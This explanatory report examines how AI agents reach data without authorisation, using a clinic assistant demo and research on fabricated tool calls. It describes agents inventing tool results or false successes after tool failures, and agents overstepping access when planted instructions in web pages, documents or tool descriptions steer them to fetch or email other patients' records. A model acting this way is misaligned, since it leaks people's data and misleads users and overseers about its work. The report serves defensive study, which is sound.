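# Hallucinated tool calls and manipulated prompts as sources of unauthorised data access by AI agents

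## How does an AI agent call a tool, and when is its access to data unauthorised?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so it can look something up, act on the result and continue until the task is finished. It works through tools, which are ordinary programs that query a database, read a file, fetch a web page or send an email. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its state over many steps and changes things outside itself, whereas a language model alone takes in text and returns text.

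Because the tools touch real records, an agent can reach or leak data that it should not. Sometimes the model makes up part of a tool call, such as an account number that nobody gave it or a permission that nobody granted. This is a hallucinated, or fabricated, tool call. In other cases, text makes the model follow instructions that its operator or user did not give, which security researchers call prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In both cases, ordinary software then carries out the resulting tool call.

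### One turn of the loop

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant for an imaginary clinic to demonstrate a flaw. This report uses an adapted version of it as the example from here on. John Doe, patient number 1, logs in to the clinic's website and chats with the assistant about his diagnoses. The assistant has one tool, which takes a patient number and returns that patient's medical history.

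The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, first assembles the model's input from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a schema for each tool. A schema is a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and the arguments with their types and sometimes their permitted values. The clinic's schema has a single required argument, `patient_id`, whose type is simply text.

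Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its Claude documentation, explains that the model receives only a tool's schema and the result of the call, not the code behind the tool. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says that the company's software inserts tool definitions into the system message as text, in a syntax the model was trained on.

Suppose John Doe asks when he last had a blood test. The model cannot answer that from its training, so it writes something like this, in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes:

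```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_patient_medical_history",
  "input": { "patient_id": "1" }
}
```

The model "never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. The harness reads the block, looks up the function with that name and passes it the arguments. The function queries the database for patient 1. The harness then puts the record in a new message, uses the `id` to match it to the call, and sends the whole conversation, including this message, back to the model. The model writes either an answer for John Doe or another call, and the loop repeats until the model makes no more calls.

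OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) documents the raw text that the company's gpt-oss models read and write. The conversation is a single string with special markers between the messages. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name in a message header, then the arguments, then a marker that signals a call. When that marker appears, the software running the model stops generation, runs the tool, appends the output to the string and resumes generation.

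Errors also come back as text. If a call lacks a required argument, the harness can return a message that the argument is missing, and Anthropic notes that Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections. If the missing value is not in the conversation, the model may make one up.

So ordinary code always sits between the model's text and the clinic's database, and that code can reject a request. In the flawed version of the assistant, the function fetches the record for any patient number it receives.

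### Roles

Since everything reaches the model as one text, the harness labels each part with a role. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, defines five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the application's builder, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for a program's output. The model can generate the name of the tool it is calling but does not choose a message's role.

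A message's role also determines its authority. A system message overrides a developer message, which overrides a user message. Tool messages have no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction in a retrieved document as information unless a higher-ranking message authorises it. Companies label tool results differently. In the gpt-oss format, the tool's name serves as the role. Anthropic has developers return a tool's result in a message with the role "user" and an inner label that marks it as a tool result.

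The ranking depends on training, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the specification. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Planted text exploits the lack of this boundary.

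Even a model that followed every role label perfectly would lack the user's identity, which it needs for data access. The label "user" marks a message as user input but does not establish that the user is John Doe. OpenAI's specification also describes the user role as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to show the model, and notes that in applications built on the company's programming interface, the assistant cannot determine whether a separate end user exists. The clinic's web server can identify John Doe because he logged in.

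### Authentication, authorisation and credentials

*Authorization*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what that person or program may do. Logging in is authentication. The *authorization* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects many official definitions. The one that fits agents best is the process of verifying "that a requested action or service is approved".

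The clinic's chat service authenticated users correctly, turning away anyone who had not logged in. But the tool did not check authorisation, because it never compared the patient number in the call with the logged-in patient's number. The schema could not catch a mismatch, since "1" and "2" are both valid text.

The harness runs a tool using a credential (a password, key or token) that the database or service accepts. The clinic's tool uses the application's own access, which covers every patient. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes other common arrangements and criticises most of them. People give agents their own logins, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and tend to give access to a whole service. Agents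 that run on a laptop under the owner's account can do whatever the owner can.

Narrower credentials are the obvious answer. Security specialists have for decades recommended least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. An agent's job is harder to define in advance. A payroll program reads the same tables every month, while an office agent may need a calendar today and the contract archive tomorrow, and its operator will be tempted to grant access to both from the start. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, and how to handle authority that a person delegates to it. As of November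 2026, NIST had published a summary of the replies and was still taking comments.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused broad credentials long before language models existed, and the standard name for one kind of these programs, the "confused deputy", comes from operating systems. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

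Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also had the compiler write statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory. The billing records were also in SYSX. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler passed that name to the operating system, the system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

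Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, because SYSX held other sensitive files and somebody might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

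Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

The clinic's tool has the same problem as the compiler, although it leaks records and the compiler destroyed them. In both cases, a program with wide access accepts a bare name from a party with narrower access and opens whatever the name points to. Hardy's remark about correct code becoming wrong also applies. A function that returns any patient's history may be sound in a program that only the clinic's doctors use, but it becomes unsafe when a developer puts a chat window for patients in front of it.

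### The wrong patient

Quarkslab got the assistant to fetch another patient's record in two ways. First, the researchers posed as John Doe and requested a medical history using someone else's number, and the assistant produced it. The same request failed after they added a sentence to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient. But when they gave the assistant a web page that looked like a diabetes study and had an instruction hidden in its code, it fetched and displayed the record of patient 2. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and Quarkslab reported no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on a current model.

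The adapted example shows how unauthorised access can also happen without an attacker. John Doe asks an innocent question about his own results. The schema requires a patient number, but neither of the system prompts that Quarkslab printed contains his. If the harness does not supply it elsewhere, the model may make up a number, such as "2".

All these routes lead to the same call, with the same tool name and `"patient_id": "2"` in the input. Software that examines only the call cannot determine whether it came from a patient seeking someone else's record, a planted document or an invention by the model. This is mostly good for the clinic, because the tool could check which records the logged-in patient may see, and that check would stop the call whatever its cause.

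### Overreach and exfiltration

If an agent calls a tool for the wrong patient, John Doe reads somebody else's record. This harm, in which a user receives data that they are not allowed to see, can be called overreach. It can occur without the data leaving the organisation. In a subtler form, which Booth and colleagues raise in their list of questions, an agent combines data from several places into one answer, and someone has to determine how sensitive the combination is and whether the user is allowed to see it.

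Exfiltration sends data to an outsider, and the data can be the user's own. Suppose the clinic gives the assistant a second tool, for sending email. John Doe uploads a document containing a planted instruction, and the assistant fetches his history and emails it to a stranger. The fetch is authorised, because he is logged in and the record is his. Only the sending is wrong, and that depends on the recipient, since he might well want his history sent to a specialist. The instruction can also be planted in a tool's description. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, and Chu describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in the description of a tool it offers. The model receives the description as text with the rest of the schema, and the agent can then pass on sensitive data without anyone noticing.

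Injection can also cause overreach, as Quarkslab's fake study did, and fabrication can also lead to exfiltration. For example, a model that invents an email address can send a record to a stranger without any attack.

The choice of credential affects the two harms differently. If the harness queried the database as John Doe, and the database enforced his rights, a call for patient 2 would return nothing, whether the model took the number from a document or invented it. The agent could still exfiltrate his own history as easily as before, because it could still read everything he is allowed to read.

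This may be why security writers identify different parts of the agent as the confused deputy. Quarkslab says it is the tool and treats the flaw as an authorisation problem that better prompts and smarter models will not fix. That fits overreach well. David C says it is the model, which is "inherently confusable". On this view, a language model, unlike a classical confused deputy, may never be fixable, so designers should limit what it can do once it is confused. This seems to describe the email case better, because both tools work as intended on data the user is entitled to, and the model misuses the authority when it chooses the recipient.

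## What forms does a fabricated tool call take, and what catches each?

Besides a patient number, the clinic's assistant could invent a tool, the name of an argument or the contents of a medical record. In practice, the main difference between these inventions is whether anyone finds out. Sometimes the harness cannot run the call, so it returns an error and the model can try again. In other cases the call runs and the answer looks like any other, so nothing flags the mistake.

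*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) separates mistakes in choosing a tool from mistakes in filling in the call. An agent may choose a tool that does not exist or is irrelevant to the task, or it may give a suitable tool wrong, missing or made-up arguments. The table below follows that division but lists argument names and argument values separately, because different checks catch errors in each. It also adds results that the model makes up.

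| What is wrong | Example at the clinic | What the harness receives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool does not exist | A call to `get_blood_tests`, which nobody built | A name with no matching function | Loudly |
| The tool does not fit the task | John Doe asks about opening hours and the assistant fetches his history | A valid call | Silently |
| The argument name is invented | `patient_number` instead of `patient_id` | One argument missing and one unknown | Usually loudly |
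| The argument value is invented | Patient "2" for John Doe | A valid call | Silently if the value exists; otherwise it depends on the tool |
| The result is invented | A blood-test date that is not in the record | An ordinary final answer | Silently |

### Invented tools and unsuitable ones

The harness looks up each function by name, so a call to an invented tool fails at the lookup. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives an example from a small open model. A user had submitted a monthly report and wanted to mark the task as completed. The right tool was `todo`, which accepts "complete" as a value for its type-of-change argument. The model called `todo.complete` instead. A person would guess what it meant, but no function has that name, so the call fails.

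A call to a real tool that does not fit the task is harder to catch, because the call itself is valid. Detecting the error requires interpreting the user's request, which the harness does not do.

The agent may notice afterwards that it called the wrong tool, since the result tends to be visibly irrelevant. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine models that are now old. They cut recorded runs off partway, added a mistaken call and measured how many tasks the agent still completed. After a call to the wrong tool, GPT-4o's completion rate fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%, and the largest Qwen2.5 model's rate stayed at about 73%. Some smaller models did much worse. Even when the agent recovers, the call has already run, which is too late if the tool has sent an email.

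### Blocking the next token

Developers can use constrained decoding to rule out many malformed calls before the model finishes writing them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. In constrained decoding, that software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may follow the text so far. Before each pick, it sets the probability of every token the grammar forbids to zero and scales up the rest proportionally so that they sum to one.

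Suppose a factory's tool takes a station identifier, and its schema permits only the values S1 to S6. After the opening quotation mark, the model might give "B" a probability of 0.9 and "S" a probability of 0.05. The grammar allows only "S", whose probability becomes 0.05/0.05, or 1. The software then chooses a digit from 1 to 6 in the same way, after which only a closing quotation mark can follow. This prevents the model from writing "BOND-1", but the grammar contains no information about which station does the bonding, so the model can still choose the wrong one.

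Dang and Ermon describe this masking as standard for models that generate text from left to right. Their method extends it to diffusion language models. These models fill in many positions at once, so tokens that are each acceptable alone can combine into something invalid.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documents a mode that applies constrained decoding to a tool's inputs. Anthropic guarantees that the tool name exists and that the arguments match the schema. For example, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers will receive 2 and never "two". To exclude invented argument names, the schema must also forbid extra fields. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* explains that setting `additionalProperties` to false does this. Without that setting, an extra argument can get through, which matters if the tool accepts undocumented arguments.

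The errors that constrained decoding removes are often trivial. In Dang and Ermon's examples, a model wrote `PerPage` where the schema required `perPage`, and `ddirected_by` instead of `directed_by`. Constrained decoding corrected both, along with the invented `todo.complete`.

However, restricting the tool name can make unsuitable calls more common. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of permitted tool names may leave the model no way to decline to call a tool, which is the right choice when none applies. Adding that choice to the list may not be enough. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) included "None" among the permitted names. The restriction raised one small model's accuracy at selecting tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark, but on another it lowered the reliability score of Qwen2.5-3B, a still smaller model, from 83.6% to 60.9%. According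 to the paper, the restriction probably pushed the second model towards naming a tool when none was appropriate.

The guarantee also depends on how well the software translates the schema into a grammar. *DConstrain* (2026) describes a new compiler for such grammars and includes an audit of XGrammar, a commonly used engine. The audit covered 305 schemas that the new compiler had rejected. XGrammar produced grammars for 298 of them, and for 124 of those, a search found complete text that XGrammar accepted but the original schema forbade. Because these schemas were difficult, the audit does not give an error rate for ordinary tools such as the clinic's, whose very simple schema has a single text argument. But a developer who relies on an elaborate schema for security should probably also validate the finished call against it.

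A schema check cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the schema. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) mentions Google Calendar, whose documentation limits a page of results to 250 entries. The limit appears in the argument's description, where the model can read it, but not in the argument's schema, although schemas can state a maximum.

### Wrong values that fit the schema

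The clinic's text-only schema permits "2". A stricter schema that required digits, or even listed every patient at the clinic, would also permit it, so constrained decoding would not block the value.

Dang and Ermon show the same problem in a less serious setting. In BFCL-Live, a benchmark of real-world function-calling requests, a user asked for an air conditioner to be set to cool mode and mentioned neither a fan speed nor a temperature. The schema permitted low, medium and high fan speeds. The model chose high and added a target temperature of 24, while the reference answer had medium and no temperature. Across the benchmark, constrained decoding raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a small diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5%. Every constrained call obeyed its schema, so the remaining 28.5% were well-formed calls that the scorer marked wrong. Some were near misses, such as a location with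 more detail than the reference answer, and larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind.

Anthropic's page lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" among the benefits of strict mode. That is fair for types and required fields, but a patient number still needs validation because a fabricated one can match the schema.

Agents also seem poor at noticing a wrong value once the tool has accepted it. Gurram (2026) measured this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. After an agent wrote its first call, and before the harness ran it, Gurram's software replaced one argument with a wrong value that fitted the schema, such as another city or another patient's identifier. It then compared the final answer with the one the same model gave in an untouched run of the same task.

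The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 such pairs. Among runs where the altered call went through without error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The swap turned 286 right answers into wrong ones, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The base rates are high partly because the models were older and the harness did not show them the tools' schemas. Xiong and colleagues found something similar with planted errors. A wrong value lowered task completion by 13.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 13.0 for the 72-billion-parameter version, so a tenfold increase in size hardly helped. GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points.

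Asking another model to check the answer may not help either. Gurram had three language models judge the same pairs of runs, and their judgments showed errors increasing by 2.5 points, while a comparison with the correct data showed an increase of 22 points. The judges had only a description of each task, and an answer about the wrong patient can still match that description.

Some tools reject wrong values, which makes fabrications easier to count. For example, a coding agent gets an error when it tries to open a nonexistent file. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes bugs in software projects. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (about 8%) relied on something false, such as a file or function that did not exist. Over 85% of these were wrong file paths or wrong names in Python code. Only 12.7% broke the tool-call schema, and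 constrained decoding could have prevented those at most. The researchers found candidate calls through error messages, so the count leaves out any call that opened a real but irrelevant file.

Even failures that produce a visible error disrupt an agent's work. Agents that recovered took a median of three steps to do so, and in 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never successfully retried the failed command. Their remedy, StateMirror, identifies what a call assumes and checks it against the actual files and code before the call runs. If something is missing, StateMirror gives the agent a specific warning. Agents corrected 95.0% of the flagged calls in a controlled test and 97.8% during live runs. The detector caught 72% of the bad calls in a hand-labelled set, and about 6% of its warnings were false alarms.

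All of these checks ask whether something exists. For a coding agent that is most of the problem, but patient 2 exists.

### The station that did not exist

In a factory database, an invented value may cause no error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from the development of a factory analytics assistant at Siemens. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and its tools searched data from simulated factories. A user asked for trends in non-conformances (parts that fail to meet their specification) at the bonding station.

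The assistant searched for records where the station was "BOND-1", but the production line's six stations were named S1 to S6, and the bonding station was S4. The query was valid, so the database returned zero rows rather than an error. The assistant took the empty result to mean "no failures recorded" and reported that the bonding station's quality was excellent. In fact, the station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week.

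Chethan then measured how often this happens in six simulated set-ups: aerospace, pharmaceuticals, cars, electronics, food and drink, and warehousing. Each had the same 12 tools and one question per tool, making 72 questions in total. They were ordinary requests such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?", so the model always had to turn an everyday name into an identifier. In one condition, the identifier was free text. In the other, the schema permitted only values that the software had taken from that site's configuration, with information about each attached.

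With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%). The inventions all sound plausible, such as "CNC-BAY-A" for a machining station and "TABLET-PRESS-1" for a pharmaceutical press. The rate ranged from 33% in warehousing to 50% in pharmaceuticals and in food and drink. With the site's real list, the model invented none, and Chethan counted all 72 results as correct.

The paper is inconsistent about what happened to the other free-text calls. Its results table lists 31 invented identifiers, 27 empty results and 14 correct results, which add up to 72. But in the text, the 27 empty results came from the invented identifiers, and the other four inventions caused database errors. On that reading, 27 calls have no reported outcome. The 43% figure is the same either way, because separate breakdowns by industry and by type of tool also add up to 31. It is less clear how many of the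 calls led to a falsely reassuring answer.

In this small study, Chethan, a Siemens employee and the sole author, tested one model on simulated data, and warns against applying the 43% to other models. The comparison was with no restriction at all, the weakest alternative. Chethan did not test putting the valid identifiers in the prompt, and says that a plain list of permitted values would probably have removed most of the errors without the extra information about each station.

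The 0% result is more general because it depends on software rather than the model's judgement. If the schema permits only S1 to S6 and the decoder enforces it, no model can output BOND-1. A model could still output S3 when S4 was correct. That error did not occur here, but five of the six set-ups had only six stations, and the other had 14.

Chethan's system also has a check outside the model. If a call contains an unknown identifier, the software rejects the call before it reaches the database and gives the agent the valid options. The agent then corrects BOND-1 to S4.

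The clinic could not copy either measure directly. Anthropic tells developers not to put protected health information in a schema, including its lists of permitted values, because it stores compiled schemas separately from messages and without the same protections. An error message that lists every valid patient number would also give patients information they should not have. A check against the full list would still accept "2" from John Doe, because it would reject only numbers that belong to no patient.

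### Results that no tool returned

A model can also skip the tool and invent its result. No schema applies to the final answer because it is ordinary text. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting such errors, has separate labels for answers that contradict the tool's result, answers that add unsupported material, and answers that refer to an action no available tool can perform, such as offering to book something without a booking tool.

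Gurram measured how often 13 models reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Gurram used a simple set of rules that missed some cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Most of these inventions depended on a flaw in the harness. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs with no tool call, the model had written a call and a final answer in one go. The harness checked for a final answer first and ended the run when it found one, so the call never ran and the user received the result the model had expected. OpenAI's gpt-oss format avoids this because generation stops at the marker that signals a call. The interface also makes a large difference to how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with its native function-call format.

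A harness keeps a record of every call, so it can at least check that a tool ran before passing on an answer that depends on one. Checking the content is harder. Gurram tried a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. For one model, it withheld 62 answers, of which only about a quarter were wrong. This was worse than withholding answers at random, partly because the rule reacted to list numbering and parts of dates.

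### When the tool fails but reports success

Sometimes a tool runs but returns nothing the agent can use. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with 1,024 items from 16 kinds of fictional internal system, including banking, stock control and medical results. Each item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as an account balance. The model has to call the tool, which always fails in one of eight ways. In two, it returns an error status. In the other six, it returns the status "ok" with a value that is missing, blacked out, garbled, out of date, cut off or in the wrong structure.

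The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's response could not support, or if it gave a false reason for refusing, such as a policy that does not exist. The main analysis covers 688 items. It leaves out another 336 in which the question fell outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal citing that limit would have been true.

With a typical operator's prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest. Removing that instruction lowered the figure to 10.17%. The type of failure mattered far more:

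| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| "ok", value cut off | 3.5% |
| "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| "ok", value garbled | 23.3% |
| "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |

The model reported failures accurately when the tool declared them, and had trouble when it had to infer them. The 45.3% may overstate how often the model invented a balance, though, because the researchers also counted an answer as a fabrication if it repeated the unusable content as though it were the value. A customer who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" gets a useless answer but is unlikely to believe a false number. The published rates do not separate these answers from invented balances.

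The best remedy was a short prompt addition that required the model to write a line before answering, stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED. It also listed the kinds of response that count as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. When the prompt told the model to verify the tool's response but gave it no failure status to report, the rate was 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly needed an explicit alternative to answering. They examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails.

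The status line worked less well in other people's prompts. In CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, it reduced dishonest answers from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the domains set aside for testing. A harness can also check the line. When the model declared a failure, the rest of the answer was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half of cases. A harness could therefore hold back any answer without a status line.

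The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that several generations have since replaced, although three other older models showed the same pattern. A larger model from the same family labelled the answers, and one person checked only 30 of the labels. The benchmark does not measure how often real tools fail in these ways, because its tools were simple stand-ins. It also cannot measure how often the extra line would lead a model to reject a good result, because every tool response in it was unusable.

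That last gap matters for cases like BOND-1. The instruction counts an empty result as a failure, so it might well have prevented the false report about the bonding station. But it might also make an agent report a failure for a station that had no defects, because the database returns zero rows in both cases. The tool can distinguish them by looking up the station first and returning an error if it doesn't exist. Sethi and colleagues suggest this kind of change as future work, with software at the tool's boundary turning hidden failures into declared ones. The model already reported declared failures honestly.

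## Why do models fabricate tool calls, and does training stop it?

The harness causes some fabrication, for example when it ends a run before a call executes. The rest comes from the model, and experiments support two causes. Models tend to use particular tool names and arguments, and they make more mistakes when the schema they are given uses different ones. Training a model to reason before it acts also seems to make it more likely to make a tool call when no suitable tool exists. Researchers have tried to remove both tendencies by training or editing models, with mixed results.

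### Habit

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured these habits by giving models requests with no tools attached. They sampled ten tool calls from each model for each request and recorded the share that used the most common tool name. This share ranges from 0.1, when all ten names differ, to 1, when all ten are the same. Over 300 requests, six open models averaged between 0.61 and 0.78.

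The researchers then sorted the requests into five groups by strength of habit. When the real tool matched the habit, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose the wrong tool about 5% of the time in every group. When they swapped in an equivalent tool with another name and a reworded description, the error rate rose from 18.3% in the group with the weakest habits to 79.0% in the group with the strongest. Invented argument names also rose, from 8.4% to 35.0%, but wrong argument values rose only from 7.8% to 16.2%. Habit therefore explains invented argument names, such as `patient_number` instead of `patient_id`, much better than wrong values, such as patient "2".

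For their main test, Qi and colleagues prepared six versions of the tool list for each of about 1,000 requests. Every list had at most ten tools, including one that could do the job. The table gives the range for four recent strong models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Set-up | Example | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | `currency_conversion.get_rate` | Wrong tool | 3.9–8.6% |
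| Equivalent tool with another name | `fx_historical_lookup` | Wrong tool | 19.6–31.4% |
| Reworded description | "conversion rate" becomes "mid-market reference rate" | Wrong tool | 9.1–14.6% |
| Renamed arguments | `from_currency` becomes `source_unit` | Wrong tool or arguments | 20.2–27.8% |
| New name, description and arguments | All of the above | Wrong tool or arguments | 28.4–39.1% |
| Similar tools added | `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast` | Wrong tool | 13.6–20.3% |

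GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest error rate in every set-up, but renaming a tool without changing its description still raised that rate fivefold. The test is harsher than most real renaming because the new names share no words with the old ones. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`. The wrong-tool rate also counts both calls to invented tools, which a harness can catch, and calls to real tools that do not fit the request. All four models ran with reasoning switched off.

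The mismatch is detectable inside the model before it writes anything. Qi and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish requests where the tool matched the habit from requests where it did not. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe was right 87.2% of the time, but only 53.2% when the researchers removed the tool list. The probe's score also predicted errors. Among the mismatched requests, the model chose the wrong tool for 19.6% of the lowest-scoring fifth and 81.2% of the highest-scoring fifth. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports detecting bad tool calls from internal activations with up to 86.4% accuracy.

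A probe might respond only to unfamiliar wording. To test this, Qi and colleagues gave some tools new names that were just as different in spelling but still recognisable, such as `retrieve_weather_data` instead of `geo_obs_historical`. These names scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.81 for the conflicting names and 0.24 for the model's preferred ones, so unfamiliarity seems to account for part of the signal. However, `retrieve_weather_data` is also a clearer name, and this comparison cannot separate clarity from habit. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out every such explanation.

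*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* provides more direct evidence by renaming tools to suit the model. A model suggests 32 names for a tool based on its description, and the method adopts the name with the most near-identical variants among the suggestions. In small models, this reduced errors involving made-up tool names by 80%. It also raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at recognising that no tool was suitable from 43.6% to 60.6%, although a few other scores fell slightly. The method is practical for developers who control their tool names, but they might need to repeat it when they change models.

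### Training to reason

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training a model to do this makes it fabricate more tool calls. It uses two tests built around 296 tools. In the first, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the second, the user describes a task that needs a particular tool, but the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. In both tests, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing.

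A user asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to look up a restaurant with `get_restaurant_address`, a tool it did not have. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Another language model scored the answers, counting one as fabricated if it claimed to have a missing tool, tried to use it, or supplied the information anyway. The first test is somewhat leading because the user implies that the tool exists.

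Yin and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and the other called tools directly. Both used the same data, scoring and settings. The table also includes two attempts to fix the reasoning version.

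| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Fabrication, no tool | Fabrication, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a prompt instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

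The jump from 41.4% to 90.2% is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because the reasoning version also learned its task much better. Every task in the training data came with tools that could solve it, so training never rewarded the model for declining. A model that learned the task better might therefore fabricate more even if reasoning itself had no effect.

A control experiment partly answers this objection. Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model only on mathematics problems, without tools, and fabrication still rose on both tests as training progressed. Overfitting to tool tasks cannot explain that result. But they did not also train the model on mathematics without reasoning, so the control does not show whether reasoning or reinforcement learning caused the increase.

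The tool-trained model had not become worse in general. Its score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that the training had gone well.

How training changes the model internally is less clear. After the mathematics training, activations shifted much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign that the training damaged the model's handling of tools. But after the tool training, activations shifted about as much on mathematics as on tools, which does not fit that explanation well.

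### Larger and newer models

These training experiments all used small models. Yin and colleagues also tested pairs of finished models, and the larger pairs showed a smaller rise in fabrication with reasoning. With no tool available, the fabrication rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Both have 671 billion parameters. For Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion, the rate was 1.0%, compared with 4.4% for its reasoning counterpart. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so these gaps are weaker evidence of its effect than the controlled comparison.

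Other results on the effect of reasoning conflict. Yin and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised fabrication from 36.2% to 56.8% when the only tool was irrelevant. But Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* that reasoning made Qwen3 models less likely to call a tool needlessly and more likely to omit a call they needed. This may be because Ke and colleagues counted only actual calls, while Yin and colleagues also counted answers that the model made up without calling anything. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered three Qwen models' overall scores for finding and selecting tools, in one case from 0.461 to 0.268, but that test did not measure fabrication.

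The evidence for frontier models is indirect. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning on and off, using questions about simulated worlds that involved no tool calls. Reasoning lowered Opus's error rate on questions about what was there from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised it on questions about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Sonnet showed the same pattern.

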